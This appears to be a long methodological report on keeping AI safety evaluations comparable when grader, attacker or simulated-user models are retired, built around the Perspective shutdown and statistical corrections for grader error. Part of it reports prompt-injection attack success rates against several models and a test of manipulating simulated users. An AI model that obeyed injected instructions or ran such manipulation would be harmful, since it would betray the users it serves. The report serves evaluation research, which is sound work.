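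Many of the changed labels were clear improvements. Perspective gave the prompt "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" a toxicity score of 0.84 in 2020 and 0.11 in 2023. The score for the start of a sentence about an Indian technology company fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Scores for several prompts with unusual compound swear words rose from below 0.25 to above 0.5. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) tested the new model on a set of deliberately difficult examples and found that it still had serious weaknesses.

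Jigsaw was therefore right to retrain, but it should have kept the old versions available under their own names. Researchers could then have used the same classifier to compare this year's model with last year's, while moderators used the best current one. The larger of the new models has about 268 million parameters, so its weights would take up only about half a gigabyte, and storing several versions would have cost very little. Another part of Google managed a similar change better. In October 2021, Google Cloud's *Service announcements* (2021) warned users of its image-reading service that a new model would change the distribution of confidence scores, and gave them 90 days to test it.

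### The shutdown and the rescued scores

Jigsaw told users about the shutdown in an email, which the GitHub user qixils (2026) copied into *Add Perspective API* on 8 January 2026. Users had almost a year's notice, more than most vendors promise. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI has advanced, that demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen, and that it will not offer direct help with migration. It stopped accepting new access requests after February. Researchers were still using the tool that winter. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), from January, uses it to grade models from Google, Meta and Mistral.

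Hartmann and colleagues responded by scoring as much public data as they could. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, they sent Perspective 6.2 million records from 77 datasets and received scores for 5.9 million. Most of the records that failed were in languages Perspective does not support. For each record, they published an identifier, the six scores and the time of the request. They left out the texts, partly to respect the original datasets' licences and access rules. Users therefore have to download the texts separately, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

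These scores have several uses:

- **Checking old results:** a researcher can test whether a published finding about one of the 77 datasets still holds with the 2026 scores, or with a threshold other than 0.5.
- **Measuring drift:** RealToxicityPrompts is in the collection, so its sentences now have scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026.
- **Training an imitation:** a team can train an open-weight classifier to predict the scores from the texts. Two of the datasets appear twice, and the team should remove the duplicates before setting aside test data.

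Most of the 241 papers used versions of Perspective that Jigsaw had replaced long before this scoring, so the scores do not reproduce those versions' grading. The scores may also come from more than one version, because Jigsaw could have updated the model during the three months of scoring and the records would show only when each score was made.

Stored scores also cannot be used to grade a new model's outputs. A model built to imitate Perspective could grade them, but it would copy Perspective's mistakes and add its own. After 31 December, nobody will be able to check how closely it matches Perspective on text from new models. Anyone who plans to build one and still has access should use Perspective to score a large sample of current models' outputs before then. Jigsaw could solve most of these problems by releasing the model versions and the instructions it gave to human labellers, as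 Hartmann and colleagues have asked.

### Ten requirements for a shared measurement tool

Hartmann and colleagues argue that a research field should own the tools it measures with. They derive five technical requirements and five governance requirements from Perspective's failures.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Perspective's record |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A citable version behind every result | No version numbers |
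| Validity | A clear statement of what the tool measures and where it stops working | One-sentence definitions; some researchers used toxicity scores to measure hate speech |
| Context | Input about the speaker, the target and earlier messages | One text at a time, and only the first 501 characters |
| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree | A score adjusted to a dataset that is half toxic, unlike real discussions |
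| Multiple languages | Separate testing in every language | 18 languages; one insult scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi |
| Independence | Open source, with no company in control and no grading of models built from the tool's own labels | Google owned it, and researchers used it for both labelling and grading |
| Transparency | Open weights, training data and labelling instructions | Useful papers and documentation, but little about the labellers |
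| Legitimacy | A definition that affected communities help to write, with their disagreements on record | Jigsaw chose the definition |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits and published corrections | Jigsaw published some of its own bias tests |
| Sustainability | Several funders, so that one can leave | A single funder, which is leaving |

Some of the requirements are more urgent than others. Reproducibility alone would have prevented the errors in HELM's ranking, because HELM could have scored every model with the same version. Open weights, which fall under transparency, would have kept the tool usable after Jigsaw shut down the API. The other requirements mainly concern whether the scores measure what researchers think they measure, since even a perfectly versioned classifier could mistake a dialect for abuse.

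Some of the requirements also conflict. Context and transparency both require more personal data about the people in a conversation and the people who label it. Legitimacy may require a new definition of toxicity as communities' views change, but results under a new definition can't be compared with older ones unless the old version of the grader still runs. Open weights make a grader easier to game. Hartmann and colleagues discuss the privacy problem, but they derived the requirements from a single case and have not built a tool that meets them.

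They compare the list with existing tools and conclude that no available classifier is both reproducible and valid. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and it covers only seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free and runs behind an alias, much as Perspective did. The open-weight classifiers Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let evaluators write the definition into the prompt. Researchers seldom record prompt versions carefully, but they can easily fix this by storing the exact prompt with the weights.

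### Paying for a shared tool and running it

Several organisations already do parts of the work. The research group EleutherAI maintains widely used evaluation software that gives each test a version number, which goes up after any change that would affect results. MLCommons, a non-profit with members from industry and universities, runs a versioned safety benchmark. In 2022 it also took over Dynabench, a testing platform that began at Meta, so a company's research tool can survive after the company stops running it. Wikimedia, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, has run a scoring service. Its *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* gave users about a month's warning of a change in how the service reports on its models, and Wikimedia ran the old and new systems side by side.

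Money is the harder problem, and Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate the cost. Computing should be cheap for a model the size of Perspective's, but human labels cost more. At the $1.84 per reply that Souly and colleagues paid, labelling 2,000 new texts in each of Perspective's 18 languages would cost about $66,000. Staff and skilled labellers for less common languages would add to that, but a few universities and foundations could afford the total together.

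They would have to keep paying, though, because the tool needs new labels as language changes, and research grants usually end after a few years. Universities also give researchers little credit for maintenance. Hartmann and colleagues want the academic associations for computational linguistics, computing and communication research to set up a permanent working group with its own funding. Until that exists, a sensible minimum is to publish every version's weights. Researchers could then still run the classifier if the money ran out, although it would gradually become outdated.

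### How a general-purpose grader differs

Some of Perspective's problems apply less to general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, when they are used as graders. An evaluator can usually avoid unannounced retraining by pinning a snapshot, and a general-purpose model can take a whole conversation as input, which Perspective cannot.

In other respects, a general-purpose grader is harder to keep stable than Perspective. Its scores can change because of random sampling or an edited prompt template. Perspective takes no prompt and does not generate its answer word by word, so a changed score on the same text points to a change on Jigsaw's side. A research field could also train and host a classifier of Perspective's size, but not a model comparable to a leading commercial one.

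When a general-purpose grader is shut down, the evaluator can give its replacement the same criterion, because the evaluator wrote it, though the new model may interpret it differently. Jigsaw's one-sentence public definition of toxicity is much less useful for replacing Perspective, because it differs from the instructions Jigsaw gave its labellers. Labellers could mark a comment as toxic if it either was rude or seemed likely to make people leave, but the public definition requires both.

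## Replacing a grader, attacker or simulated user

An evaluator can keep old and new results comparable if both graders score the same conversations before the old one becomes unavailable. To do this, the evaluator stores full transcripts and raw grader responses, runs both graders on the same transcripts, compares their verdicts, corrects each rate for the errors of the grader that produced it, and reports where the grader changed in the series of results. Perspective's users could not do this because each new version replaced the last.

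### Storing the transcripts and running both graders

The new grader has to receive exactly the same input as the old one. The developer in the invented example should therefore store every conversation in full, including the system prompt, the tool calls and their results, and any images. The developer should also store the old grader's raw responses, because an empty reply may have been recorded as "harmless".

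Each score also needs a record of the grader and template that produced it. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a system card, the report on abilities and safety that a company publishes with a new model. The card, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, had described a grading change on the BenchCAD benchmark that the published runs did not yet include. Readers could not have found this mistake from the scores alone.

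The developer should finish adapting the grading template before the overlap run, using transcripts other than the run's 400 conversations. If it rewrites the template until the new grader agrees with the old one on those 400, their agreement will be poor evidence that they would agree on new conversations. In the overlap run, each grader scores all 400 conversations twice, as with the anchor set.

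### Comparing the verdicts

In the invented example, the old grader flags 40 conversations and the new one 62. The overlap run shows how these flags overlap:

| | New grader flags | New grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader flags | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Old grader passes | 26 | 334 | 360 |
| Total | 62 | 338 | 400 |

The graders agree on 370 conversations (92.5%), but 26 of the 30 disagreements go the same way. If the graders were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about six times in 100,000 (McNemar's test).

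The size of the difference matters more than the test. Let a be the number of conversations that only the old grader flags, b the number that only the new one flags, and n the total. The difference in rates and its 95% confidence interval are:

(b − a)/n ± 1.96 × √(a + b − (b − a)²/n) / n

With a = 4, b = 26 and n = 400, the difference is 5.5 percentage points, with an interval of about 2.9 to 8.1. An evaluator who treated 10% and 15.5% as results from two separate sets of conversations would get a wider interval, from 0.9 to 10.1. The paired calculation is more precise because both graders read the same conversations, so differences between conversations cancel out.

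People then read the 30 disputed conversations without knowing which grader flagged which. They find only one harmful conversation, and it is among the 26 that only the new grader flagged, so the other 25 of those flags are false alarms. Overall, the old grader was right about 25 of the 30 conversations and the new one about 5.

Showing that two graders differ takes much less work than showing which one is better. Liu and colleagues had to replace a gpt-4o-mini grader that checked whether database queries matched users' questions. They compared two candidates, Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.7, on 382 queries. The candidates disagreed 52 times about whether a query was unfaithful to the question, and Qwen was the stricter grader in 47 of those cases. The sample deliberately included many queries that Qwen had flagged, which probably exaggerates the imbalance. Two of the researchers then labelled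 the 96 queries on which the graders' ratings differed, and agreed with Qwen on 57 and with Opus on 39. Chance could explain that split, and the researchers estimate that they would have needed about 380 cases to determine which grader was better.

### Correcting the rate

The true rate of harm cannot be calculated from the 30 disagreements alone, because nobody has read the 370 conversations on which the graders agree. Depending on how many of the 36 conversations that both graders flagged were harmful, the total would be between one and 37 of the 400 (0.3% to 9.3%), plus any harmful conversations that both graders missed. In the invented example, a complete review would find 22 harmful conversations among the 36 and one among the 334 that neither grader flagged. Together with the one found among the disagreements, that makes 24.

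To estimate the true rate without a complete review, the developer needs each grader's error rates. As before, s is the share of harmful conversations the grader catches, c is the share of harmless ones it correctly passes, and p is the true rate. Writing q for the observed rate and solving the earlier formula for p gives:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

- **Old grader:** (0.100 + 0.952 − 1) / (0.917 + 0.952 − 1) = 0.052 / 0.869, or about 6%.
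- **New grader:** (0.155 + 0.896 − 1) / (0.958 + 0.896 − 1) = 0.051 / 0.854, or about 6%.

The correction gives the same true rate for both graders, so the rise from 10% to 15.5% came entirely from the change of grader. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders.

The correction works badly when s + c − 1 is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. For the old grader, an error of one percentage point in c changes the corrected rate by about one point. For a grader close to chance, with s = 0.60 and c = 0.50, the same error would change it by about nine points.

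The formula can also return a negative rate. If the new grader flagged only 9% of a later set of conversations, the corrected rate would be about −1.6%, because its false alarms alone should produce more flags than that. A slightly negative result may be due to chance, but a clearly negative one means the grader's error rates have changed and the developer needs new labels.

A very low rate from a weak grader is even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader that recognised only about a fifth of the known types of defect in conversations with transaction agents. In one test, the grader reported no defects at all. The paper concludes that such a result sets no upper limit on the true rate without human labels.

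### How many human labels the correction needs

The two corrected rates match exactly because the example uses the graders' true error rates on these 400 conversations, which a developer would know only after labelling every conversation. In practice, the developer estimates s and c from a smaller labelled set, and any error in those estimates affects the corrected rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Apart from small adjustments for sample size, it uses this variance for the corrected rate:

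[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of graded conversations, m₀ is the number of harmless transcripts with human labels, and m₁ is the number of harmful ones. The numerator adds up the uncertainty in q, c and s. When harm is rare, p² is tiny, so errors in c matter far more than errors in s. The next table shows approximate 95% intervals around the corrected 6% when the developer has labelled 50 harmful transcripts and a varying number of harmless ones.

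| Harmless transcripts labelled | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% to 13.3% | 0% to 16.2% |
| 200 | 1.3% to 10.7% | 0% to 12.2% |
| 500 | 2.0% to 10.0% | 0.9% to 11.1% |
| 2,000 | 2.4% to 9.6% | 1.6% to 10.4% |

The intervals shrink little after 500 labels because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 400 graded conversations. Lee and colleagues recommend first labelling about ten harmful and ten harmless transcripts, then using the grader's errors on them to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds. In this example, their rule gives about seven harmless transcripts for each harmful one with the old grader, and nearly nine with the new one.

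If people labelled all 400 conversations, the interval would run from about 3.7% to 8.3%, narrower than any in the table. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected model grader gives a more precise result than human grading with the same number of human labels. The grader does best when about half of the items are positive, and the share in safety tests is usually far from half. With the error rates in the example, the old grader would need about 11% more human labels than human grading to reach the same precision, and the new one slightly more than twice as many, even with an unlimited supply of conversations to grade. In Lee and colleagues' tests, none of seven graders beat human grading on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

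A developer interested only in these 400 conversations can use fewer human labels by choosing which ones people read. People have already read the 30 on which the graders disagreed. Reading the 36 that both graders flagged would bring the number of harmful conversations found to 23. If people then read a random 100 of the remaining 334 and found no harm, up to about 3% of the 334, or ten conversations, could still be harmful. The total would lie between 23 and 33, or 5.8% to 8.3%, after 166 labels.

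The correction is most useful when the developer can apply the same s and c to several later evaluations. The proportion of harmful transcripts in the labelled set doesn't have to match the proportion in the test, so the developer can add harmful examples from earlier red-teaming. But the grader has to make errors at the same rate in both sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing the labels for another target depends on this assumption. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders' accuracy varied from one target to another, so the developer should label some new transcripts for each major version of the assistant.

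The developer also must not choose the labelled transcripts from those the grader flagged. Liu and colleagues measured their gpt-4o-mini grader's agreement with people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.04 on a set drawn mainly from queries the grader had flagged, and 0.42 on 200 queries chosen at random. A set full of disputed cases is useful for finding how a grader fails, but it gives the wrong values for s and c.

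Another method starts from the human labels. Suppose people label a random 100 of the 400 conversations and find seven harmful, and the new grader flags 17 of the same 100. The grader flags 15.5% of all 400, so the sample seems to contain slightly more harm than the full set. The method therefore lowers the human figure of 7% by part of the 1.5-point difference. Subtracting 0.4 times the difference, for instance, gives 6.4%. This estimate can be more precise than one corrected with s and c, but the proportion of harm in the labelled conversations must differ from that in the rest only by chance. Adding extra harmful examples to the labelled set would bias the estimate.

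A grader that misreads one conversation is likely to misread others that share its scenario. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. People had labelled 164 pairs, which gave s = 61/70 and c = 91/94. To calculate the interval, the researchers drew whole papers at random 10,000 times instead of individual pairs, and varied s and c each time to reflect the small number of labels. A safety evaluator can draw whole scenarios in the same way.

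### Version changes in a study of 12 essay graders

Research on essay marking indicates how much a grader's strictness can change between versions. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used 12 models to grade 2,377 school essays that people had already scored. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam and 1,400 were in English. Each model graded each essay at least three times. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

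On the Brazilian essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human average and the strictest 189 points below it. Yet all 12 models ranked the essays about equally well, and their correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. An evaluator who compared the models only by correlation would have missed the 219-point gap between the most lenient and the strictest.

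The study included five pairs of older and newer models, and average scores shifted by more than chance would explain in all five:

| Change of version | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

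Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next, so an evaluator can't predict the direction of a change from the model family. Agreement with the human scores also clearly changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected strictness to change and agreement to stay about the same.

After the planned analyses, Sunkavalli tested some remedies on the same data. Re-scoring 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. With 100 human-scored essays for each version, the evaluator could also remove the average difference. One group of essays had seemed to lose 133 points when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5. After correction, the apparent loss averaged 0.1 points, and a single correction would usually be within 13 points of the truth.

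The correction worked much less well on individual essays. Subtracting each model's average error reduced the typical error across all the models from 191 points to 160, and a more flexible correction reduced it to 154. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays failed under Nova Lite but passed under the human scores. The correction reduced this share to 10%, but another 16% of all the essays then passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong. Grading each essay several times made a model's scores more consistent but not more accurate.

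One grader also became unavailable during the study. Sunkavalli used all 12 models through Amazon Bedrock, which restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English parts. A regular check with 12 fixed essays revealed the problem when every request failed. The comparison with Sonnet 4.5 was still possible because Sonnet 4 had already graded all the Portuguese essays.

Several of these findings probably apply to safety graders too. A newer model from the same family can be stricter or more lenient, agreement figures can hide the difference, and a correction that gives the right average can leave many individual verdicts wrong. In the invented example, the correction gives a rate of 6% but doesn't show which of the new grader's 62 flags are false alarms, so the developer still needs people to read the flagged conversations before it acts on any of them.

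The check with 20 essays does not work for most safety verdicts, because they are either "harmful" or "harmless" and cannot move by a few points as an essay score can. When the false-alarm rate rises from 4.8% to 10.4%, the evaluator should expect only about one extra flag in 20 harmless transcripts. The evaluator could make small shifts easier to see by also asking the grader for a score from 0 to 100, but would have to test the new template first.

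The sizes of the shifts do not carry over either. In the English part of the study, the order of the graders from lenient to strict changed considerably when Sunkavalli reworded the marking instructions, and several models' strictness differed between the two collections of essays. The models also had to answer in at most 100 tokens, which left no room to reason before grading. All the models ran on one platform, so some of the shifts could come from its serving stack. A safety evaluator should expect a new version to shift the results but has to measure the size of the shift on their own transcripts.

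### Reporting the break

The developer should end the old grader's series and start a new one, with both graders' results for the version they share. Suppose the old grader retires before the next version of the assistant is ready:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the assistant | 10% | 15.5% |
| Second version of the assistant | Not available | 12.9% |

A chart should show the fall from 15.5% to 12.9% under the new grader as a separate line, not joined to the old grader's 10%. The developer should publish the counts from the overlap run (36, 4, 26 and 334) so that anyone can repeat the paired comparison. Readers also need both graders' identifiers and templates, the human labels, and the corrected rates with their intervals.

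If the safety case's 12% ceiling refers to the true rate of harm, the developer can compare it directly with the corrected 6%, but if it refers to the old grader's observed rate, the developer has to convert it. An observed 12% with the old grader corresponds to a true rate of about 8.3%, which the new grader would score as about 17.5%. The assistant's 15.5% is below that, so it still meets the original standard, although the uncertainty in s and c also applies to the converted ceiling. Raising a published limit from 12% to 17.5% will look suspicious even if the arithmetic is sound, so the developer should have a reviewer approve the conversion before anyone tests the next version.

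### Why attackers and simulated users are harder to replace

Stored conversations cannot show what a new attacker would have achieved, because the new attacker's first message would have led to a different conversation. To compare the old and new attackers, evaluators therefore have to run both against the same version of the target, with the same settings, scenarios and grader.

This also takes more data, because the comparison loses most of the advantage of pairing. Suppose one attacker elicits harmful replies in 10% of conversations and the other in 5%. The developer needs about 430 new conversations with each attacker to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7.5% would take about 2,000 with each. Using the same scenarios for both attackers and comparing the results scenario by scenario can reduce these numbers somewhat.

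The developer should keep the old version of its assistant in case the vendor retires the attacker model before the new version is ready. The developer can then test the replacement attacker against the old version first and the new version afterwards. If the attacker and the assistant changed at the same time, the developer couldn't tell which one caused a difference in the results. An outside evaluator whose target is also a hosted model may not be able to do this, because the vendor may retire the target too.

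The rate correction for graders has no equivalent for attackers. Two graders estimate the same quantity, the number of harmful conversations, and people can check which estimate is closer. An attacker's success rate describes how the target behaves under that particular attack, so the old and new attackers' rates can differ and both be correct. A conversion between the two rates that was worked out on one target may also fail on another.

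Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how badly it can fail. Anthropic used Shade, an attacker from the security company Gray Swan, to test for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. Gray Swan had trained a stronger version of Shade, and the card gives results for both versions against the same four models in the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. These are the results with reasoning switched on and without Anthropic's additional detectors for prompt injection:

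| Target | Old attacker: successful attempts | New attacker: successful attempts | Old attacker: scenarios with a success | New attacker: scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 7 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 27 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 31 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

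The success rate rose about sixfold for Fable 5.1, 34-fold for Opus 5 and 65-fold for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 went from the second most resistant model to the least resistant. With the new attacker, all four models are close to the maximum number of scenarios with at least one success, so that measure hardly separates them. An evaluator who replaces an attacker should therefore check that the test can still distinguish between targets.

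The change of attacker also affected which model answered. Anthropic ran these tests with its safety classifiers on, so Claude Opus 4.8 answered some requests in place of Fable 5.1. Among requests that received a valid response, Opus 4.8 answered 95% in the old attacker's run and about 64% in the new attacker's. It also gave the response in every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 tests. The 9.3% and the 56.9% therefore mostly measure how well Opus 4.8 resists the two attackers, combined with how often each attacker triggered the classifiers.

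The target's settings can also change unnoticed. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning, because the API had begun to turn it on by default. Anthropic's card reports corrected results.

Replaying an old attacker's stored messages works for attacks that consist of a single fixed message, but it favours newer targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of attacks that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models refuse these attacks less often than Astra does, which OpenAI says it expected. Gray Swan's benchmark of stored attacks has the same problem, so Anthropic now reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions that produced the attacks. OpenAI also uses attackers that adapt to the target's replies over several messages, which avoids the problem but requires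 the attacker to be available.

Simulated users are meant to behave like real people, so a new simulator that produces a higher rate of harm is not necessarily better. The evaluator can compare how long the old and new simulators keep talking, how much they reveal without being asked, and how often they push back after a refusal. If the simulators differ, human conversations are the best guide to which is more realistic. Matching the old simulator closely keeps results comparable, but it also reproduces any mistakes the old one made.

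Two system cards show how much simulated users can still differ from real people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 with fewer safeguards could run a campaign to manipulate simulated social media users. The model scored close to the maximum, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because a simulated user can't show whether a real person's beliefs would change and stay changed. Switching to a newer simulator would not remove that limitation.

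### How laboratories' system cards handle changed tests

AI developers often revise their own tests between releases. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards. The August card has the same warning. In shorter notes on several tables, Anthropic attributes differences from earlier cards to "routine evaluation updates".

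OpenAI and Anthropic both deal with this by including older models in the new tables, which is sound practice because the old and new models then take the same test. But OpenAI's scores for an older model come from its latest version, which may differ from the original release. If a score differs from the figure in an earlier card, a reader can't tell whether the model, the grader or the test items changed. None of these warnings includes an estimate of the grader's effect. OpenAI or Anthropic could measure it by re-scoring one stored set of replies with the old and new graders.

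In the August card, OpenAI is more cautious about its jailbreak results, calling them "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the evaluation. A model passes only if none of its replies in a series of attempts is harmful, so a single false alarm by the grader can turn a success into a failure. OpenAI notes that results vary more as the number of attempts rises. A small change in the grader's false-alarm rate could therefore have a large effect on the final score.

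The card for Claude Mythos Preview has a more useful comparison, between audits run by two different models. Anthropic normally has an earlier model investigate a new one and grade the transcripts, partly so that the new model does not grade itself. But Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at drawing out worrying behaviour, so Anthropic ran the audit once with a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had fewer safeguards and once with Mythos Preview itself. Each audit normally has 2,300 sessions per target, based on about 1,150 scenarios.

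The choice of investigator changed the specific findings but not the overall trends. Anthropic found no measure on which Mythos Preview was significantly worse than an earlier model in one audit and significantly better in the other. This is good evidence that the main comparisons did not depend on the auditor, but weaker evidence that the two auditors are interchangeable, because a measure could still go from significantly worse in one audit to no clear difference in the other. The investigator and the grader also changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Grading both sets of transcripts with both models would do so without any new conversations.

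OpenAI changed some of its alignment tests in September 2026, after publishing the Astra card. It kept the original results in the card's main text and added Astra's results on the updated tests in an appendix, so readers can see how much one model's scores moved when the tests changed. They would need results for at least one more model to know whether the change affected every model equally.

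## Judging evidence whose models can no longer be run

Auditors, regulators and others often read a safety case after a vendor has retired the grader or attacker model, when only the evaluator's records remain. They can still judge how much to trust the result by answering five questions and then sorting the evidence into one of four classes.

### Five questions about an old result

1. **Which hosted models produced the result?** The reader needs each model's role, exact identifier and dates of use. If the safety case names only "GPT-4o", the raw logs may show which snapshot answered.
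2. **Can anyone still use those models?** The reader should try cloud platforms as well as the maker's own API, and send a test request to check which model answers. If the vendor has closed the model to new customers, the developer may still be able to run it while the auditor watches.
3. **What did the evaluator store?** The most useful records are the full transcripts, the grader's raw responses and the exact prompts. The reader can test them by picking 20 conversations at random and trying to rebuild their scores.
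4. **How far is the result from the threshold, compared with plausible grader error?** The reader counts how many verdicts would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion.
5. **Has the target changed since the test?** New weights, a new system prompt, new tools or weaker safeguards can all make an accurate old result irrelevant to the system now in use.

A missing prompt can make a result as hard to judge as a missing model does. Liu and colleagues tested their gpt-4o-mini grader with four new prompts on 234 labelled database queries, many of them disputed. With the original prompt, the grader rejected 77% of the sound queries and accepted 14% of the faulty ones. With the new prompts, it rejected at most 11% of the sound queries but accepted between 58% and 74% of the faulty ones. A reader who knew the model but not the prompt could not tell which kind of error to expect.

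*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a study of how to compare models' safety without labelled answers, provides a good example of a complete record. For each run, its software stores the identifiers of the target, auditor and grader, along with the settings, scoring rubric, transcript and verdict. The researchers published these records and the scripts that compute every reported result from them.

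Even with complete transcripts, a replacement grader may refuse to grade some of them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) asked two models to rate how the auditor had behaved in 893 Petri transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol declined to rate 9, and Claude Opus 5 declined 126, most of which were about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A regulator may care most about these transcripts, so people would have to grade them.

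Answering the fourth question requires some arithmetic. In the invented example, the grader flagged 40 of 400 conversations, and the 12% ceiling allows 48. Assuming all 40 flags were correct, the assistant would exceed the ceiling if the grader had missed nine harmful conversations, or 2.5% of the 360 it passed. Published graders often disagree with people on 5% of items or more, so a reader without human labels could not rule out that many errors.

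Claims about which of two systems is safer often hold up better under a different grader than claims about a system's unsafe rate. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared unsafe rates under three graders and found that the rates varied more than the ranking of the models. But parts of the ranking also differed between graders, so a small lead under one retired grader is weak evidence that a model is safer.

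### Four classes of evidence

The first three answers determine the class. One safety case may contain all four, so the reader should classify each result separately.

| Class | What still exists | What the evidence can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-runnable | Every model, the test items and the settings | The original claim, after a fresh run, and comparisons with new versions of the target | Claims about attacks or uses that the test left out |
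| Re-scorable | Full transcripts and the grading criterion | Claims about how much harm those conversations contained, and comparisons between versions with stored transcripts | Claims about a new version, or about how the target would resist a new attacker |
| Re-analysable | A verdict for each item, but no usable transcripts | The reported rate, its confidence interval and patterns among the flags, all as that grader saw them | Any claim that depends on the verdicts being correct, unless people labelled a suitable sample |
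| None of these | A summary figure | The fact that someone reported it, and perhaps a reason to run a new test | Any claim that the target meets a threshold |

Losing a grader or an attacker usually moves evidence from the first class to the second. People or another model can still grade the transcripts, but without the original grader, no one can check whether it would return the same verdicts. If the evaluator has also deleted the transcripts, the evidence falls to the third class.

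Published tables often belong in the last class. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) assembled safety indicators for ten AI systems from sources that used different prompts, graders and attacks. It acknowledges that its displayed table cannot by itself support a confirmatory comparison, which would require fixed versions of the data and a common test procedure. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* similarly calls a company's score on a safety benchmark "a claim, not an audited fact."

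### Three worked cases

Suppose a grader flagged 4 of 400 conversations, and the safety case sets a 12% ceiling on the true rate of harm. The vendor has since retired the grader, but the developer kept the transcripts and has not changed the assistant. The retired grader does not matter in this case, because the rate of harm could reach the ceiling only if at least 48 conversations were harmful and the grader caught fewer than one in ten of them.

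People can check this without the grader. If they read a random 100 of the 396 unflagged conversations and found nothing harmful, up to about 3% of the 396, or 12 conversations, could still be harmful. Even if all four flags were correct, the total would be about 16, or 4% of all 400 conversations. Re-scoring the conversations this way would support the claim that they met the ceiling without relying on the grader.

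Readers can also do without a retired grader if people have already scored the same runs. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded every run. Three people also divided the 396 runs among themselves and scored them without seeing the model's scores. If Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 5, readers could recalculate the results from the human scores. The results might change a little, because the grader's verdicts did not fully match the human ones (F1 of 0.82). Each run has only one human score, so readers could not measure how much people disagree.

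A second grader offers similar protection. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models help with research misconduct, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to grade 21,600 responses. The two graders agreed on 96.3% of the responses for which both returned a valid verdict. Agreement was lowest, at 92.4%, on prompts that disguised the request. Three people also labelled a sample of about 1,000 responses, and a reader should check their labels for the disguised prompts first.

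The second case is the developer's 10%, which is much closer to the 12% ceiling. Suppose the vendor has retired the grader and the developer has since released a new version of the assistant. The replacement grader flags 15.5% of the stored transcripts, which would put the old version over the ceiling. But the 166 human labels from the grader comparison put the true rate between 5.8% and 8.3%, so the evidence supports the claim that the old version met the ceiling on true harm in this test. This evidence is not a reliable guide to the new version, which has to be tested with new conversations.

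If the developer had kept only the verdicts, the same result would be re-analysable. A reader could confirm that 40 out of 400 is 10% but could not rule out the nine missed conversations that would take the assistant over the ceiling. The developer would need human labels for similar conversations with the same version or have to withdraw the claim.

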